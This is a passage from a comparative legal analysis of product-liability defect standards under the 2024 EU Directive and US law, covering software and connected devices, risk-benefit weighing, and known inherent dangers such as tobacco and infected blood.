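Point (g) covers recalls and similar interventions, whether by an authority or by the company. In a European court, a recall like that of the Tandem Mobi pumps would count in the patient's favour, but according to recital 34 it would not create a presumption of defect. That seems sensible, since a manufacturer that lost every lawsuit after a recall would have a reason to delay recalls.

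Point (h) covers the specific needs of the product's intended users. Diabetes can damage eyesight, so a dosing app for people with diabetes may be defective if its numerals are tiny and grey, even if most of the public could read them. The European Law Institute sees this point as a partial exception to the objective standard and suggests it may matter for software intended for minors.

Point (i) applies to products whose very purpose is to prevent damage, such as the smoke alarm in recital 33. If an app that should wake diabetics when their blood sugar falls at night fails to do so, that failure counts towards a finding of defect, even though the app does not itself lower anybody's blood sugar.

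### Later updates and warnings

Article 7(3) keeps the old rule that a product is not defective for the "sole reason" that a better one exists, and extends it to updates. If version 5 of a dosing app catches an error that version 4 missed, the new version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. A claimant can still use the update alongside other evidence, such as complaints of overdoses that led the company to write it. The European Union's legislators wrote in recital 35 that they wanted to protect consumer choice and encourage innovation. A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

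Under Recital 31, information supplied with a product cannot make an "otherwise defective product safe", and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A notice that strangers may be able to control an insulin pump, for example, would not make the pump any safer. Publishing a device's weaknesses would therefore do little to protect a manufacturer in Europe, though it might help under section 402A.

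But labels and instructions are among the characteristics in point (a), so courts cannot ignore them altogether. The European Law Institute considers the effect of warnings not entirely resolved. Courts could reconcile the two provisions by asking what the user can do with the information. An instruction to replace a sensor after ten days lets the patient avoid a false reading and makes the whole system safer. A patient who reads that the radio link is insecure can do little except stop using the pump.

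### The European definition beside section 402A

The European definition resembles the American ordinary-consumer test. Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, a French law professor who helped write the European Law Institute's paper, has pointed out that Europe borrowed the idea of consumer expectations from American law when American lawyers were abandoning it. By 1985 the highest courts of California and New Jersey had moved away from the section 402A test.

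The *Restatement (Third)* favours a test closer to negligence for designs, but according to the European Law Institute it has not gained widespread acceptance, and most American states have adopted strict liability as section 402A describes it. Lawyers on both sides of the Atlantic therefore still work with different versions of the same idea.

| Element | Section 402A (1965) | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
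| Condition of the product | "Defective condition unreasonably dangerous" | Lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, or that the law requires |
| Point of comparison | What the ordinary consumer would contemplate | What the public at large is entitled to expect |
| Relevant time | When the product leaves the seller | When it reaches the market, or when the manufacturer's control ends |
| Who pays | Anyone in the business of selling such products | Manufacturers first; importers and some others if the manufacturer is outside the EU; distributors only if they fail to identify a responsible company or their own supplier within a month |
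| Who can claim | Users and consumers; the drafters left bystanders open | Any natural person who suffers covered damage |
| Harm covered | Physical harm to people and property | Death, injury, some property damage, loss of private data |
| Changes after sale | Product must arrive without substantial change | Updates within the manufacturer's control count against it; anyone else who substantially modifies a product and supplies it becomes its manufacturer |
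| Manufacturer's care | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

The most important difference is that the American standard depends on what danger consumers contemplate, while the European standard depends on what safety they are entitled to expect. Suppose everyone knows that a smart door lock is easy to hack. An American manufacturer could argue that the lock is not unreasonably dangerous because the ordinary consumer contemplates the danger. A European manufacturer would also have to show that the public is not entitled to expect a safer lock. The difference also matters when the public knows nothing about the danger. Ordinary buyers have no definite idea of how a pump should check its commands, so an American jury has little to measure the danger against. A European judge can decide what level of checking people are entitled to expect without evidence that they have thought about it.

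European legislators did not require a separate finding of unreasonable danger. An injured person who proves a defect therefore cannot lose because the product was not unreasonably dangerous, as could happen in Wisconsin. Without that requirement, Olson's worry in *Cronin* about trivial flaws arises again, and the European definition of a defect must itself exclude claims based on them. If a pump showed the wrong date, the court would ask whether people are entitled to expect a correct date for their safety. The answer might be yes if the pump changes its doses on certain days, and no if it only displays the date.

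The European standard also omits the three American categories of manufacturing, design and warning defects. These categories fit software awkwardly. When a programmer types a wrong number into a dosing formula, the program departs from its intended design, as in a manufacturing defect, but every copy contains the mistake, as in a design defect. An American claimant may have to argue about which category applies, because different rules can follow. In Europe the claimant needs to show only that the program was not safe enough, and can combine a doubtful design with a confusing manual in a single argument.

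The European Law Institute thinks the definition allows a court to concentrate on how the software behaves, without examining the code or comparing it with some hypothetical "correct code". On this reading, a claimant would not have to prove that the developer could have written the program more safely. The *AI LEAD Act* would require that proof for at least some claims about design. The institute urges caution, however, because defects in traditional products are exceptions, while errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable. A court that treated every harmful error as a defect would therefore be demanding absolute safety.

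### How software became a product

The 1985 Directive applied to electricity and "movables", goods that a person can move. This definition, which the International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive* calls brief, did not mention software. The program inside a pump caused little difficulty, because the pump was plainly a movable and a patient could claim that the whole device was defective. Lawyers disagreed about software supplied without a physical object, such as a downloaded app. In recital 3 of the 2024 Directive, EU legislators acknowledged that new technologies had made the meaning of "product" uncertain.

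Article 4 of the new Directive includes software in the definition of a product. Recital 13 lists operating systems, firmware (the software built into a device), applications and AI systems as examples, and treats software as a product however it is supplied. A dosing program is therefore a product whether it is stored on the patient's phone or runs on a company's server and is used over the internet. Its developer counts as a manufacturer, and a commercial developer cannot avoid liability by giving the program away.

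The Directive exempts free and open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers publish an open-source insulin controller and a patient installs it, the patient has no claim against them under the Directive. If a pump company builds the same code into its product, the company is liable for the code's defects under recital 15. The exemption does not apply if the supplier charges for the software, or if it takes personal data in exchange and uses the data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

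The Directive does not cover services as such, but it covers many digital services as parts of a product. Article 4 defines a digital service as a "related service" if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Examples in Recital 17 include the traffic data that feeds a navigation system and a service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature. If an insulin pump depended on a remote server to calculate doses, that calculation would be a component of the pump, provided its manufacturer supplied the service or agreed to its use. Internet access is not a related service, because the manufacturer does not control it, but a pump that became dangerous whenever its connection dropped could still be defective.

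### The disputed boundary with services and information

A service counts as a related service only if it is connected to a product. When people use software on its own, courts will have to distinguish a program supplied over the internet, which is a product, from a service that uses a program. The 2024 Directive contains no test for this distinction. The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that drafted its own version of the reform in 2022, offers one in its June 2026 paper and describes it as tentative until the Court of Justice rules.

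The institute proposes asking who mainly uses the software. Someone who drives their own car uses a product, but a taxi passenger receives a service, and the taxi company uses the car. A court would consider who chose the software for the task, who decides when to run it, who feeds it commands or data, and who checks the results. A hospital that uses an AI system to look for cancer in tissue samples is the system's user. The system is a product when the patient sues its developer, but the hospital's interpretation of the results is a service. If the patient uploads photographs of her own skin to a melanoma app, she is the user and the app is a product. The institute also treats a companion chatbot as a product, because the person talking to it decides when to use it and what to type.

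The test works less well for social media, because a teenager decides when to open Instagram but its algorithms choose what she sees. The institute accepts that the selection of posts may be part of a service, and suggests two other ways to bring a claim against a platform. The first relies on *Veedfald* (C-203/99), a 2001 judgment about a hospital fluid for flushing a donated kidney. The Court of Justice treated the fluid as a product that had entered circulation, although the public body that ran the hospitals had made it for its own use. By analogy, a platform that writes its own recommendation software could be liable as the manufacturer of that software. The second treats the platform as a service related to its phone app, which is certainly software.

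Both arguments stretch the law. The fluid in *Veedfald* could be tested separately in a laboratory, but a recommendation algorithm is hard to separate from the platform it runs. The institute concedes that the Court might refuse to extend the judgment, and that calling a whole platform a component of its app may be "too far-fetched". A European claimant in K.G.M.'s position would also need to show medically recognised psychological harm, since the Directive does not cover ordinary distress.

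Information is not a product either. Recital 13 excludes the content of media files and e-books, as well as source code as such. In *Krone* (C-65/20), decided in 2021, the Court of Justice had already refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. The European Law Institute adapts that case to a social media platform. A user posts a recipe for a horseradish poultice to treat a skin disease, but mistypes the time for leaving it on as eight hours instead of eight minutes. If the platform only displays the post, the injury comes from the information and not from the platform's software. If the platform's AI system writes the recipe and makes the same mistake, the injury comes from what the software does, and the manufacturer can be liable.

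The institute adds a harder example, in which the system writes nothing but has wrongly learned to show only the recipe with the longest treatment time. The institute would hold the manufacturer responsible there too. That is persuasive when favoring long treatments is obviously a malfunction. But every platform ranks posts by some rule, and courts will find it difficult to distinguish a faulty ranking from one that merely showed someone a bad post.

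These difficulties don't arise for most connected devices. An insulin pump, for example, is a physical product, its built-in software is a component, and any remote service it needs to perform one of its functions is likely also a component.

### When the new rules apply

The 2024 Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December". Because the old rules continue only for products from before 9 December, neither Directive would have covered a product launched on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which the EU published in May 2026, corrected the date. Accounts that give the start date as "after 9 December" follow the uncorrected text.

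Older products stay under the 1985 rules, regardless of when the injury happens. Two patients with the same model of pump may therefore have different rights if one pump reached the market in November 2026 and the other in January 2027. Under both Directives, the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, so courts could receive new claims under the old rules until late 2036. If an older pump receives new software in 2027, a claimant might argue that the update is itself a new product and so falls under the new rules. Article 21, the transitional provision, does not deal with this situation.

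A directive does not by itself give an injured person a claim against a private company. Each member state must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve more countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

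Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October 2026, and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) calls it the country's first comprehensive revision of product liability since 1989. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and took comments until 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill on 4 December, five days before the deadline. At least four of the 27 member states are therefore ready, and several others will probably be late. In those that are late, an injured person will have to sue under the existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the new Directive as far as the national wording allows.

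National laws can differ on some matters but not on the definition of a defect, because Article 3 forbids both stricter and milder rules unless the Directive permits them. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the published laws and bills let a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland's draft contains no such defence. A person injured by a pump could therefore receive compensation in Finland, but not in Germany, if the flaw was undiscoverable while the pump was under its manufacturer's control.

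### Is the standard too vague?

The usual complaint about the European definition is that it does not specify how safe a product must be. Article 7(2) lists nine circumstances for judges to consider but gives none of them a fixed weight. The European Law Institute accepts that the definition gives "limited predictability" in cases that are not immediately clear, and it counts most software disputes among them. The Directive sets no numerical threshold, so the developer of a skin cancer app cannot learn from it whether the public is entitled to expect the app never to miss a melanoma or, if not, how many it may miss.

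The Court of Justice interprets the definition of a defect, but national courts apply it to the facts, so judges in two countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same app. Nicolas expects the practical effect of the German law to become clear only with the first judgments. Article 19 may help a little, because it requires member states to publish final judgments from their higher courts and the European Commission to collect them in a public database.

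Defenders of the definition reply that its vagueness makes it flexible. Legislators wrote its core in 1985, before the World Wide Web existed, and in 2024 they could apply it to learning software without replacing it. A more exact rule might have failed sooner. If the 1985 Directive had listed required safety features for medical devices, it probably would not have included authentication of radio commands. The definition also becomes more precise wherever legislators set detailed safety requirements, since lacking the safety required by law is now enough to make a product defective.

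This reply is stronger for devices than for standalone software. A pump manufacturer has detailed medical device rules to follow, and people agree that strangers should not be able to change a patient's dose. The developer of a companion chatbot has far less guidance, and people do not yet agree on what it should do. Courts will have to choose a level of safety for the chatbot, and the Court of Justice has not settled whether they may set that level by comparing the product's risks with its benefits.

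## The third view: both standards weigh risks against benefits

On the third view, the choice between "unreasonably dangerous" and "defective" makes little practical difference. Manufacturers could make almost any product safer by spending more on it or making it less useful, so a court judging a design must decide how much safety was enough. Supporters of this view think the court can do that only by asking whether a safer design would have reduced risk enough to justify the added expense or lost usefulness. Green (2009), in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, gives the extreme example of cars built like tanks. They would prevent almost all of the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year, but few people would call a family car defective for lacking that much protection.

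### *Barker v. Lull* and its two tests

In August 1970 Ray Barker was standing in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine like a tall forklift, on a building site in Santa Cruz, California. As he raised a load of lumber on ground that sloped in several directions, the load began to tip and his coworkers shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a piece of falling lumber seriously injured him.

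His main expert said that the loader needed outriggers (arms that extend to the ground to steady the machine), a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts replied that outriggers were unnecessary on the terrain the loader was meant for, and that a seat belt would slow an operator who had to get out quickly. A jury could therefore hardly judge the lack of a seat belt without comparing the injuries a belt might prevent with the risk that it would trap an operator.

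The trial judge told the jurors that Barker had to show that the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and he lost by ten votes to two. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California overturned the verdict because *Cronin* had already rejected that phrase. The court also defined a design defect, which *Cronin* had not done.

Under the first of the two tests, a design is defective if the product turns out to be less safe than ordinary consumers expect, whether they use it as intended or in another way that the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen. These expectations set only a minimum, unlike in section 402A, so a claimant who fails the first test can still win on the second.

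The second test weighs risks against benefits. The claimant has to prove that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Jurors may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what the cost and disadvantages of that design would have been. The court added this test because, as the law professor John Wade had written, consumers often have "no idea how safe the product could be made".

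In the boldest part of its decision, the court placed the burden of proof on the manufacturer. It reasoned that the cost and feasibility of other designs are technical questions the manufacturer is best able to answer. If the evidence about outriggers were evenly balanced, the manufacturer would therefore lose under the second test, whereas Barker would lose under the ordinary rule.

An association of trial lawyers supporting Barker objected that any weighing "rings of negligence", the complaint that Justice Sullivan had made about section 402A. The court answered that Sullivan's main concern had been the burden on the injured person, which the new rule lightened. It also thought weighing was often unavoidable. In an earlier case, a car had exploded in a collision because its fuel tank was in a vulnerable position, but moving the tank might have made other, more common accidents worse. Jurors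 were also to judge the loader itself, with hindsight, rather than the manufacturer's conduct, so a company that had taken every reasonable precaution could still be liable. That is a real difference from negligence, although the court conceded that the same evidence would often prove both a defect and negligence.

### The "reasonable alternative design"

The American Law Institute chose a rule less favourable to claimants in the *Restatement (Third)*, which it adopted in 1997 and published in 1998. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and if omitting that alternative made the product "not reasonably safe". *The Requirement of a Defect* (Fairgrieve and Goldberg, 2020) reprints the text.

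The claimant has to identify an alternative design. Jurors then compare the risks it would have removed with the costs it would have added, which Green calls a negligence balancing. This approach omits three features of *Barker*: the separate test of consumer expectations, the manufacturer's burden of proof, and the use of hindsight to count risks that nobody could have foreseen.

A draft of the rule added a possible exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs, a phrase that now appears in the *AI LEAD Act*. Toke (1996), in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, wanted the exception removed. He feared that claimants would use it against whole categories of product, such as cigarettes or above-ground swimming pools, and that courts would have to decide whether society was better off without them. American courts had accepted such claims only three times, he wrote,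 and legislatures had overridden each decision.

Accounts of how far the states have accepted section 2(b) seem to conflict. According to Toke, a significant majority of American jurisdictions used some form of risk-benefit test by 1996, and all courts required a safer alternative, openly or in practice. The critics whom Green cites replied that most courts had not required claimants to prove one. The European Law Institute observes that the *Restatement (Third)* has not gained widespread acceptance, which suggests that the critics were closer to the truth about the formal rule. But a state can let jurors weigh risks and benefits without making every claimant produce an alternative design, and that kind of weighing is common in the United States.

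### The formula and a smart lock

The comparison at the centre of section 2(b) fits into one line. Let *C* be the extra cost of a precaution for each unit sold, *p₀* the probability of harm without it, *p₁* the probability with it, and *H* the size of the harm in money. The manufacturer should take the precaution if

*C* < (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *H*

American lawyers call a version of this the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand, who used it in a 1947 negligence case. Germany's Federal Court of Justice makes much the same comparison under strict liability. It finds a design defective if an alternative would have improved safety enough to outweigh the extra manufacturing cost, and it measures the improvement by the importance of what is at risk and the probability of injury. *Relevance of Risk-benefit for Assessing Defectiveness of a Product*, a survey of thirteen legal systems by Santos Silva,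 Fairgrieve and colleagues, describes the German rule.

In an example with invented figures, a smart lock opens a front door on a radio command from the owner's phone. The lock does not properly check who is sending the command, and a chip that would do so costs €4. Over the life of the lock, the probability that an intruder gets in by sending a command and causes harm is 0.5 per cent without the chip and 0.1 per cent with it. When harm occurs, it averages €2,000.

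(0.005 − 0.001) × €2,000 = €8

The chip costs €4 and prevents €8 of expected harm, so the lock without it is defective. Over 100,000 locks, the manufacturer would spend €400,000 to prevent about 400 break-ins and €800,000 of harm.

Now suppose that the probability without the chip is only 0.2 per cent, and leave every other figure alone.

(0.002 − 0.001) × €2,000 = €2

The chip now costs twice as much as the harm it prevents, so the lock is not defective, even though its weakness has not changed.

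The figure that changed the answer is also the hardest to know. A manufacturer can look up the price of a chip, but it can only estimate how often intruders will use a weakness that perhaps nobody has used yet. Much therefore depends on who has to prove the figure. Under the second *Barker* test, the doubt would count against the manufacturer, and under section 2(b) it would count against the burgled owner. If checking each command sometimes kept people from opening the door in a fire, that danger would also have to be counted along with the price of the chip.

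This formula compares two designs. A second version of the test compares all of a product's benefits with all its risks, which is useful for a medicine that nobody knows how to make safer. A smart lock would probably pass this second version easily, because the court would weigh the convenience to every owner against a small number of break-ins. A claimant who can show that a cheap chip would have made the lock safer would much prefer the first version.

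### The European dispute

In *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, the German law professor Gerhard Wagner (2024) argues for weighing risks against benefits under the European definition. He starts from the criticism that ordinary people have no specific expectations about the safety of most products. If judges ask instead what people are *entitled* to expect, they still have to decide which precautions that includes. They cannot include every possible precaution, because maximum safety is unworkable. Judges must therefore look for the best level of safety, which requires knowing which precautions were available, what they cost and how much risk they would have removed.

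Wagner makes an exception for manufacturing defects, which a court can find without weighing risks against benefits. For designs and warnings, he thinks that the idea of a defect includes most of the negligence analysis. He adds that the 2024 Directive defines defects from the manufacturer's point of view, since courts must consider foreseeable use and may not find a product defective only because a better one appeared later. This last argument is weaker than the others, because those provisions determine the date and the kinds of use that a court considers, and a judge could apply them without asking what a precaution would have cost.

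His main argument is hard to rebut when the public has no settled view of a product. The law professor Jane Stapleton complained that the European definition is circular because it relies on what people are entitled to expect, which is what it ought to settle. Fairgrieve and Goldberg reply that many other legal standards, such as the "satisfactory quality" of goods, are equally open-ended. That defends the drafting of the definition but gives a judge no method for reaching a decision.

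In the English case *Wilkes v DePuy International* (2016), the steel stem of a patient's artificial hip broke three years after the operation. Mr Justice Hickinbottom reasoned that no effective medical product is free of risk, so safety is relative and a court must weigh such a product's potential benefits against its risks. He also allowed courts to consider cost and how easily the manufacturer could have avoided a risk, although an earlier English decision, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), had ruled avoidability out. He found that the hip was not defective.

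*Wilkes* supports the third view only in part. Hickinbottom refused to import the detailed American rules and treated risk and benefit as circumstances that a judge may weigh along with others, such as compliance with technical standards. A later judge followed this flexible approach in *Gee v DePuy* (2018). The flexibility creates uncertainty, and *One Step Forward and Two Steps Back in Product Liability* (2017), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, criticised *Wilkes* for giving little guidance on when a product is defective.

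The other national decisions do not clearly support either side. Wagner argues that France's highest civil court opposes weighing risks against benefits, citing its 2012 and 2013 rulings on a hepatitis B vaccine. Santos Silva and colleagues read those rulings more narrowly, as only stopping lower courts from relying on the balance of risks and benefits alone. In 2018 the same court overturned a judgment in favour of the maker of a contraceptive pill in a case about a young woman who had died of a blood clot in the lung. The lower court had relied on the warning in the leaflet, when it should also have asked whether the seriousness and frequency of such clots outweighed the pill's benefits. France is therefore not the clear counterexample that Wagner takes it to be, at least for medicines.

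Austrian courts have generally avoided the risk-benefit test, and their supreme court dismissed one manufacturer's argument that a warning sign would have spoiled the look of its product. Yet in 2010 the same court said that where a risk is unavoidable, judges should consider its size and likelihood together with the product's benefit. Spain's supreme court did not weigh risks against benefits in a case about breast implants that the manufacturer had sold without properly testing the oil inside them. It held the implants defective although nobody had established that the oil was toxic. Judges in the thirteen systems seldom mention the test, and when they appear to use it, they nearly always do so implicitly.

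### Does weighing bring fault back in?

Opponents argue that when a European court weighs costs, it is asking whether the manufacturer behaved reasonably, the question strict liability was supposed to remove. The Directive refers to safety, not cost, and its closed list of defences does not include the argument that a product's benefits justified its risks. Supporters can answer that a manufacturer needs a defence only if its product is defective.

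Eleonora Rajneri, who co-wrote the comparative article, raises an objection that is harder to answer. The usual argument for strict liability is that producers can insure themselves and spread the cost. This works for exploding bottles because a producer can predict roughly how many will explode. A drug company that knows how many patients will suffer a serious side effect is in the same position. If a court excuses the company because the drug benefits the public, the few injured patients bear the loss so that everyone else can benefit.

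In *Barker*, the Supreme Court of California distinguished its test from negligence because the manufacturer had the burden of proof and the jury used hindsight. These reasons apply less in Europe. Under the 2024 Directive, the claimant normally has to prove the defect, although some presumptions help, and most of the national laws and bills published so far keep the defence for undiscoverable defects. A European court that weighed costs under those rules would come closer to negligence than *Barker* did. Wagner points out that liability would still be strict in one important respect, because an importer would also be liable for a design it had nothing to do with.

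In June 2026 the European Law Institute took no position on whether weighing risks against benefits is helpful or whether the Directive permits it. It regards both questions as disputed until the Court of Justice decides them. Santos Silva and colleagues had suggested that the Court would first need to say whether the definition refers to people's real expectations, which would leave no room for weighing. The objective standard in recital 30 has since removed that obstacle. Santos Silva and colleagues also doubted that the American comparison of two designs would fit the Directive's aim of dividing risks fairly between producers and injured people, but most of them thought that a comparison of overall risks and benefits could.

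### Where expectations and balancing give different answers

The two methods can lead to different results, so the third view is not entirely right. In *Luque v McLean*, which the Californian court decided on the same day as *Cronin*, a lawnmower had an unguarded hole that any user could see, so it was probably no more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would contemplate. The court held that a jury could still find the mower defective, and a jury that weighed the danger against the price of a guard might easily do so.

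The opposite result is also possible. *Denny v Ford Motor Co* (1995) concerned a Ford Bronco II, an off-road vehicle that rolled over when its driver braked to avoid a deer. New York's highest court held that such a vehicle could pass the risk-benefit test for strict liability while its seller was still liable for breach of implied warranty, which depends on how people expect a product to perform in ordinary use. A high, narrow vehicle may be worth its risks on rough tracks, but someone driving it to the shops expects it to stay upright. According to Fairgrieve and Goldberg, however, the court thought the two standards would usually produce the same result.

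Green identifies another type of case that doesn't require weighing risks against benefits. A gun that goes off when nobody has touched the trigger is defective, whatever caused the fault and whatever it would have cost to prevent. He thinks the drafters of section 402A had such failures in mind and never meant to settle how much safety a manufacturer should design into a product that works as intended. Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third)* still covers these cases, letting a jury infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, without proof of a specific fault.

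The smart lock with the lower probability of attack falls between these two situations. Under section 2(b) its owner would lose, because the chip cost €4 and would have prevented only €2 of harm. Under the first test in *Barker* the owner could argue that a front-door lock should not open for a stranger, and the price of the chip would be irrelevant. A European claimant could make a similar argument from Article 7(2)(i), since keeping intruders out is arguably a way of preventing damage and a lock that lets them in has failed at its main purpose. Wagner's reasoning suggests a reply, which is that nobody is entitled to a precaution that costs more than it saves. That reply is more persuasive when the feature slightly improves a good lock than when the lock cannot work as a lock without it.

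## When a known danger belongs to the product

A knife that cuts a cook's finger is still working as intended, because the same edge slices bread, and neither American nor European courts would hold its manufacturer liable. A lock that opens for a stranger, by contrast, has failed at its purpose. The manufacturer of a connected device would like courts to treat hacking like the knife cut, as a risk that people accept when they buy any wireless product. Whether that argument can succeed depends on why courts excuse the knife manufacturer.

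### Why an inherent danger is not a defect

One reason is that people expect inherent dangers. Comment i excuses good whiskey because everyone knows its effects, and the European Commission took the same position before the 1985 Directive. Mrs Flesch, a member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission about products that are risky by nature. Viscount Davignon replied for the Commission in June 1980 that nobody can expect safety from risks that are "inherent in that product and generally known", and gave the damage that alcoholic drinks do to health as an example.

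The exchange appears in the High Court's judgment in *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001), an English case about infected blood. Mr Justice Burton, who decided the case, read Davignon's answer as an explanation of how the definition of a defect works, not as an exemption for certain types of product. The owner of a gun cannot complain that guns are dangerous, but he can complain if his gun explodes when he pulls the trigger.

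The danger is also often inseparable from the product's use. A blunt knife is safer than a sharp one but cuts poorly. An above-ground swimming pool is shallow, so anyone who dives in may break their neck, but a pool deep enough for diving would be a different product. A danger can belong to a product even if buyers don't want it. Drinkers want the alcohol, but no smoker wants the carcinogens, as the defendants in the blood case pointed out. So if a device manufacturer argues that a vulnerability belongs to its product, a plaintiff can't fully rebut the argument by showing that no customer wanted the vulnerability.

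If courts treated inherent dangers as defects, they would in effect ban whole categories of product. Under an official comment to the *Restatement (Third)*, reprinted by InDret, alcoholic drinks, firearms and above-ground pools are defective only if the claimant proves a manufacturing defect, an inadequate warning or a reasonable alternative design. Arguing that such products should not be sold at all is not enough. Courts have generally concluded that legislatures and administrative agencies are better placed to decide whether a popular but dangerous product should stay on the market.

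This rule would apply to a patient who argued that nobody should sell an insulin pump with a radio, but not to one who argued that the radio should have checked who was sending the command, because that is a proposal for a better design of the same product.

### Medicines that nobody can make safe

Medicines are the most sympathetic case because people need them. *Two Roads Diverged in a Yellow Wood* (Liu, 2003) reports that most American courts extend comment k, which discusses the rabies vaccine, to therapeutic drugs in general. The concern is that strict liability would discourage companies from developing new drugs. In practice, a drug manufacturer is therefore liable only under a negligence standard, usually for failing to warn.

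In 1980 the American Chamber of Commerce in Belgium asked European legislators to include specific language on "unavoidably unsafe but useful products", modelled on the American comment k, but they left it out. A European drug manufacturer has to argue either that its product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, or that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

Warnings are important to the argument about expectations. As Fairgrieve and Goldberg explain, some warnings show users how to handle a product safely, while others tell them about an unavoidable risk so they can decide whether to take it. Burton thought the public could accept a drug's side effects only if it had heard of them. Under the 2024 Directive, though, an otherwise defective product remains defective even if its side effects are listed, and may remain so even if it has a large benefit. In *Wilkes*, Mr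 Justice Hickinbottom imagined a drug that greatly helps most patients but kills or seriously injures a few, for reasons nobody can discover, and thought a court could still find it defective.

### The Danish test and the smoker who lost

Danish courts have made these ideas into a test. Danish lawyers use the term "systemic damage" for harm from a product's known and unavoidable danger, and the producer is not liable for it. Burton, who knew a version of the term from the Danish writer Børge Dahl, did not much like it. According to Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, the defence succeeds only if the court finds that the product's dangers are known and that the scientific and technical community regards them as unavoidable.

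The leading example is a Danish tobacco case, U.2015.572H. Allan Lykke Jensen had smoked for almost 50 years before he stopped in 2005, and he had heart trouble among other health problems. He claimed 53,000 kroner, about $9,000, from two tobacco companies. According to The Local, he was the first person in Denmark to sue the industry over the effects of smoking. The Danish Supreme Court rejected his claim in November 2014, as two lower courts had done. According to Tobacco Reporter's *Court says smoking risks known by late 1950s*, the court reasoned that the cigarettes were not defective, that the risks of smoking had been "generally known" when Jensen started, and that it was common knowledge that smokers find it hard to stop.

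Jensen accused the companies of adding addictive substances to their cigarettes, as The Copenhagen Post's *Tobacco giants wins historic case against ex smoker* (2014) reports, and of understating the tar and nicotine on the packets. This was a better argument than that smoking is dangerous, because if he had persuaded the court, his injury would have come partly from a danger that no smoker knew about. The cigarettes would then have resembled the adulterated tobacco in comment i more than the good tobacco.

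This test depends on what the public knows, regardless of what the individual smoker knows. Jensen was 67 when he lost, so he apparently started smoking as a child in the late 1950s and can hardly have understood the risk.

It is harder to say how much the public has to know. The Supreme Court of Norway (2003) dismissed a similar claim, under Norway's unwritten rules of strict liability, about a man who began smoking in 1953 and died after developing lung cancer. The court of appeal had required more than a vague belief that smoking was bad for the heart. It held that strict liability ended once people generally knew that about one smoker in four would die early, which it dated to the beginning of 1964 at the latest. The widow wanted a stricter standard, under which perhaps three quarters of the population had to understand the risk, and she argued that this had not happened until 1975. The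 manufacturer replied that strict liability ended as soon as a sensible person would take the risk into account. The Norwegian appeal judges and the Danish Supreme Court placed general knowledge of much the same danger several years apart. They had different evidence and rules, but judges evidently have a lot of room in deciding when a danger is "generally known".

In Chambers's very broad statement of the Danish rule, damage from an unavoidable risk of using a product does not amount to a defect, even if the product fails to comply with regulations. The part about non-compliance may not survive the 2024 Directive, under which a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective. In many cases this conflict will not arise, because a danger that regulations require manufacturers to remove is probably avoidable.

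### Infected blood

The English blood case is the hardest one for the view that known and unavoidable dangers are never defects. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products received after 1 March 1988, mostly during surgery or just after childbirth. Specialists had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood carried this infection, and they estimated the share in Britain at between 1 and 3 per cent. The blood service did not screen donations for the virus until September 1991, and it argued that the risk had been unavoidable. It also could not stop supplying blood, as a company might withdraw a product.

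Burton held that the blood was defective, although this defence looks strong. Doctors knew about the danger, the service said that nobody could remove it, and patients needed the blood. The service argued that people cannot legitimately expect the unattainable.

Burton's answer depended partly on whose knowledge counts. Doctors and surgeons knew of the risk but told only patients who asked, and very few did. The definition of a defect refers to what the public at large is entitled to expect, so what the medical profession kept to itself was irrelevant. Burton did not accept that a patient was expecting, or entitled to expect, "a form of Russian roulette". To rely on public acceptance of the risk, the service would have needed at least publicity and probably express warnings. Even those might not have been enough, because the 1985 Directive does not let producers exclude their liability.

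Burton also relied on differences between bags of blood. About 99 bags in 100 were safe, as the service intended, and he called the infected bag a "non-standard" product. The service objected that all blood came from the same risky raw material, so every bag carried the same danger until somebody used it. Burton found this "very philosophical". By that reasoning, the manufacturer of a million tyres could excuse the one that burst by pointing to an occasional weakness in rubber. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reasoned similarly in 1995 about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The bottler had used seven different inspections, but the court held that consumers' expectations of a bottle did not change because the crack was impossible to find.

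Cigarettes differ from infected blood on both points. The public knows the dangers of smoking, and every properly made cigarette carries them. Only some smokers fall ill, but the cigarettes in a packet are all alike, unlike the bags of blood. i-law, a legal publisher, concludes from Burton's judgment that the public's acceptance of a product's dangers will probably never count in favour of a non-standard unit.

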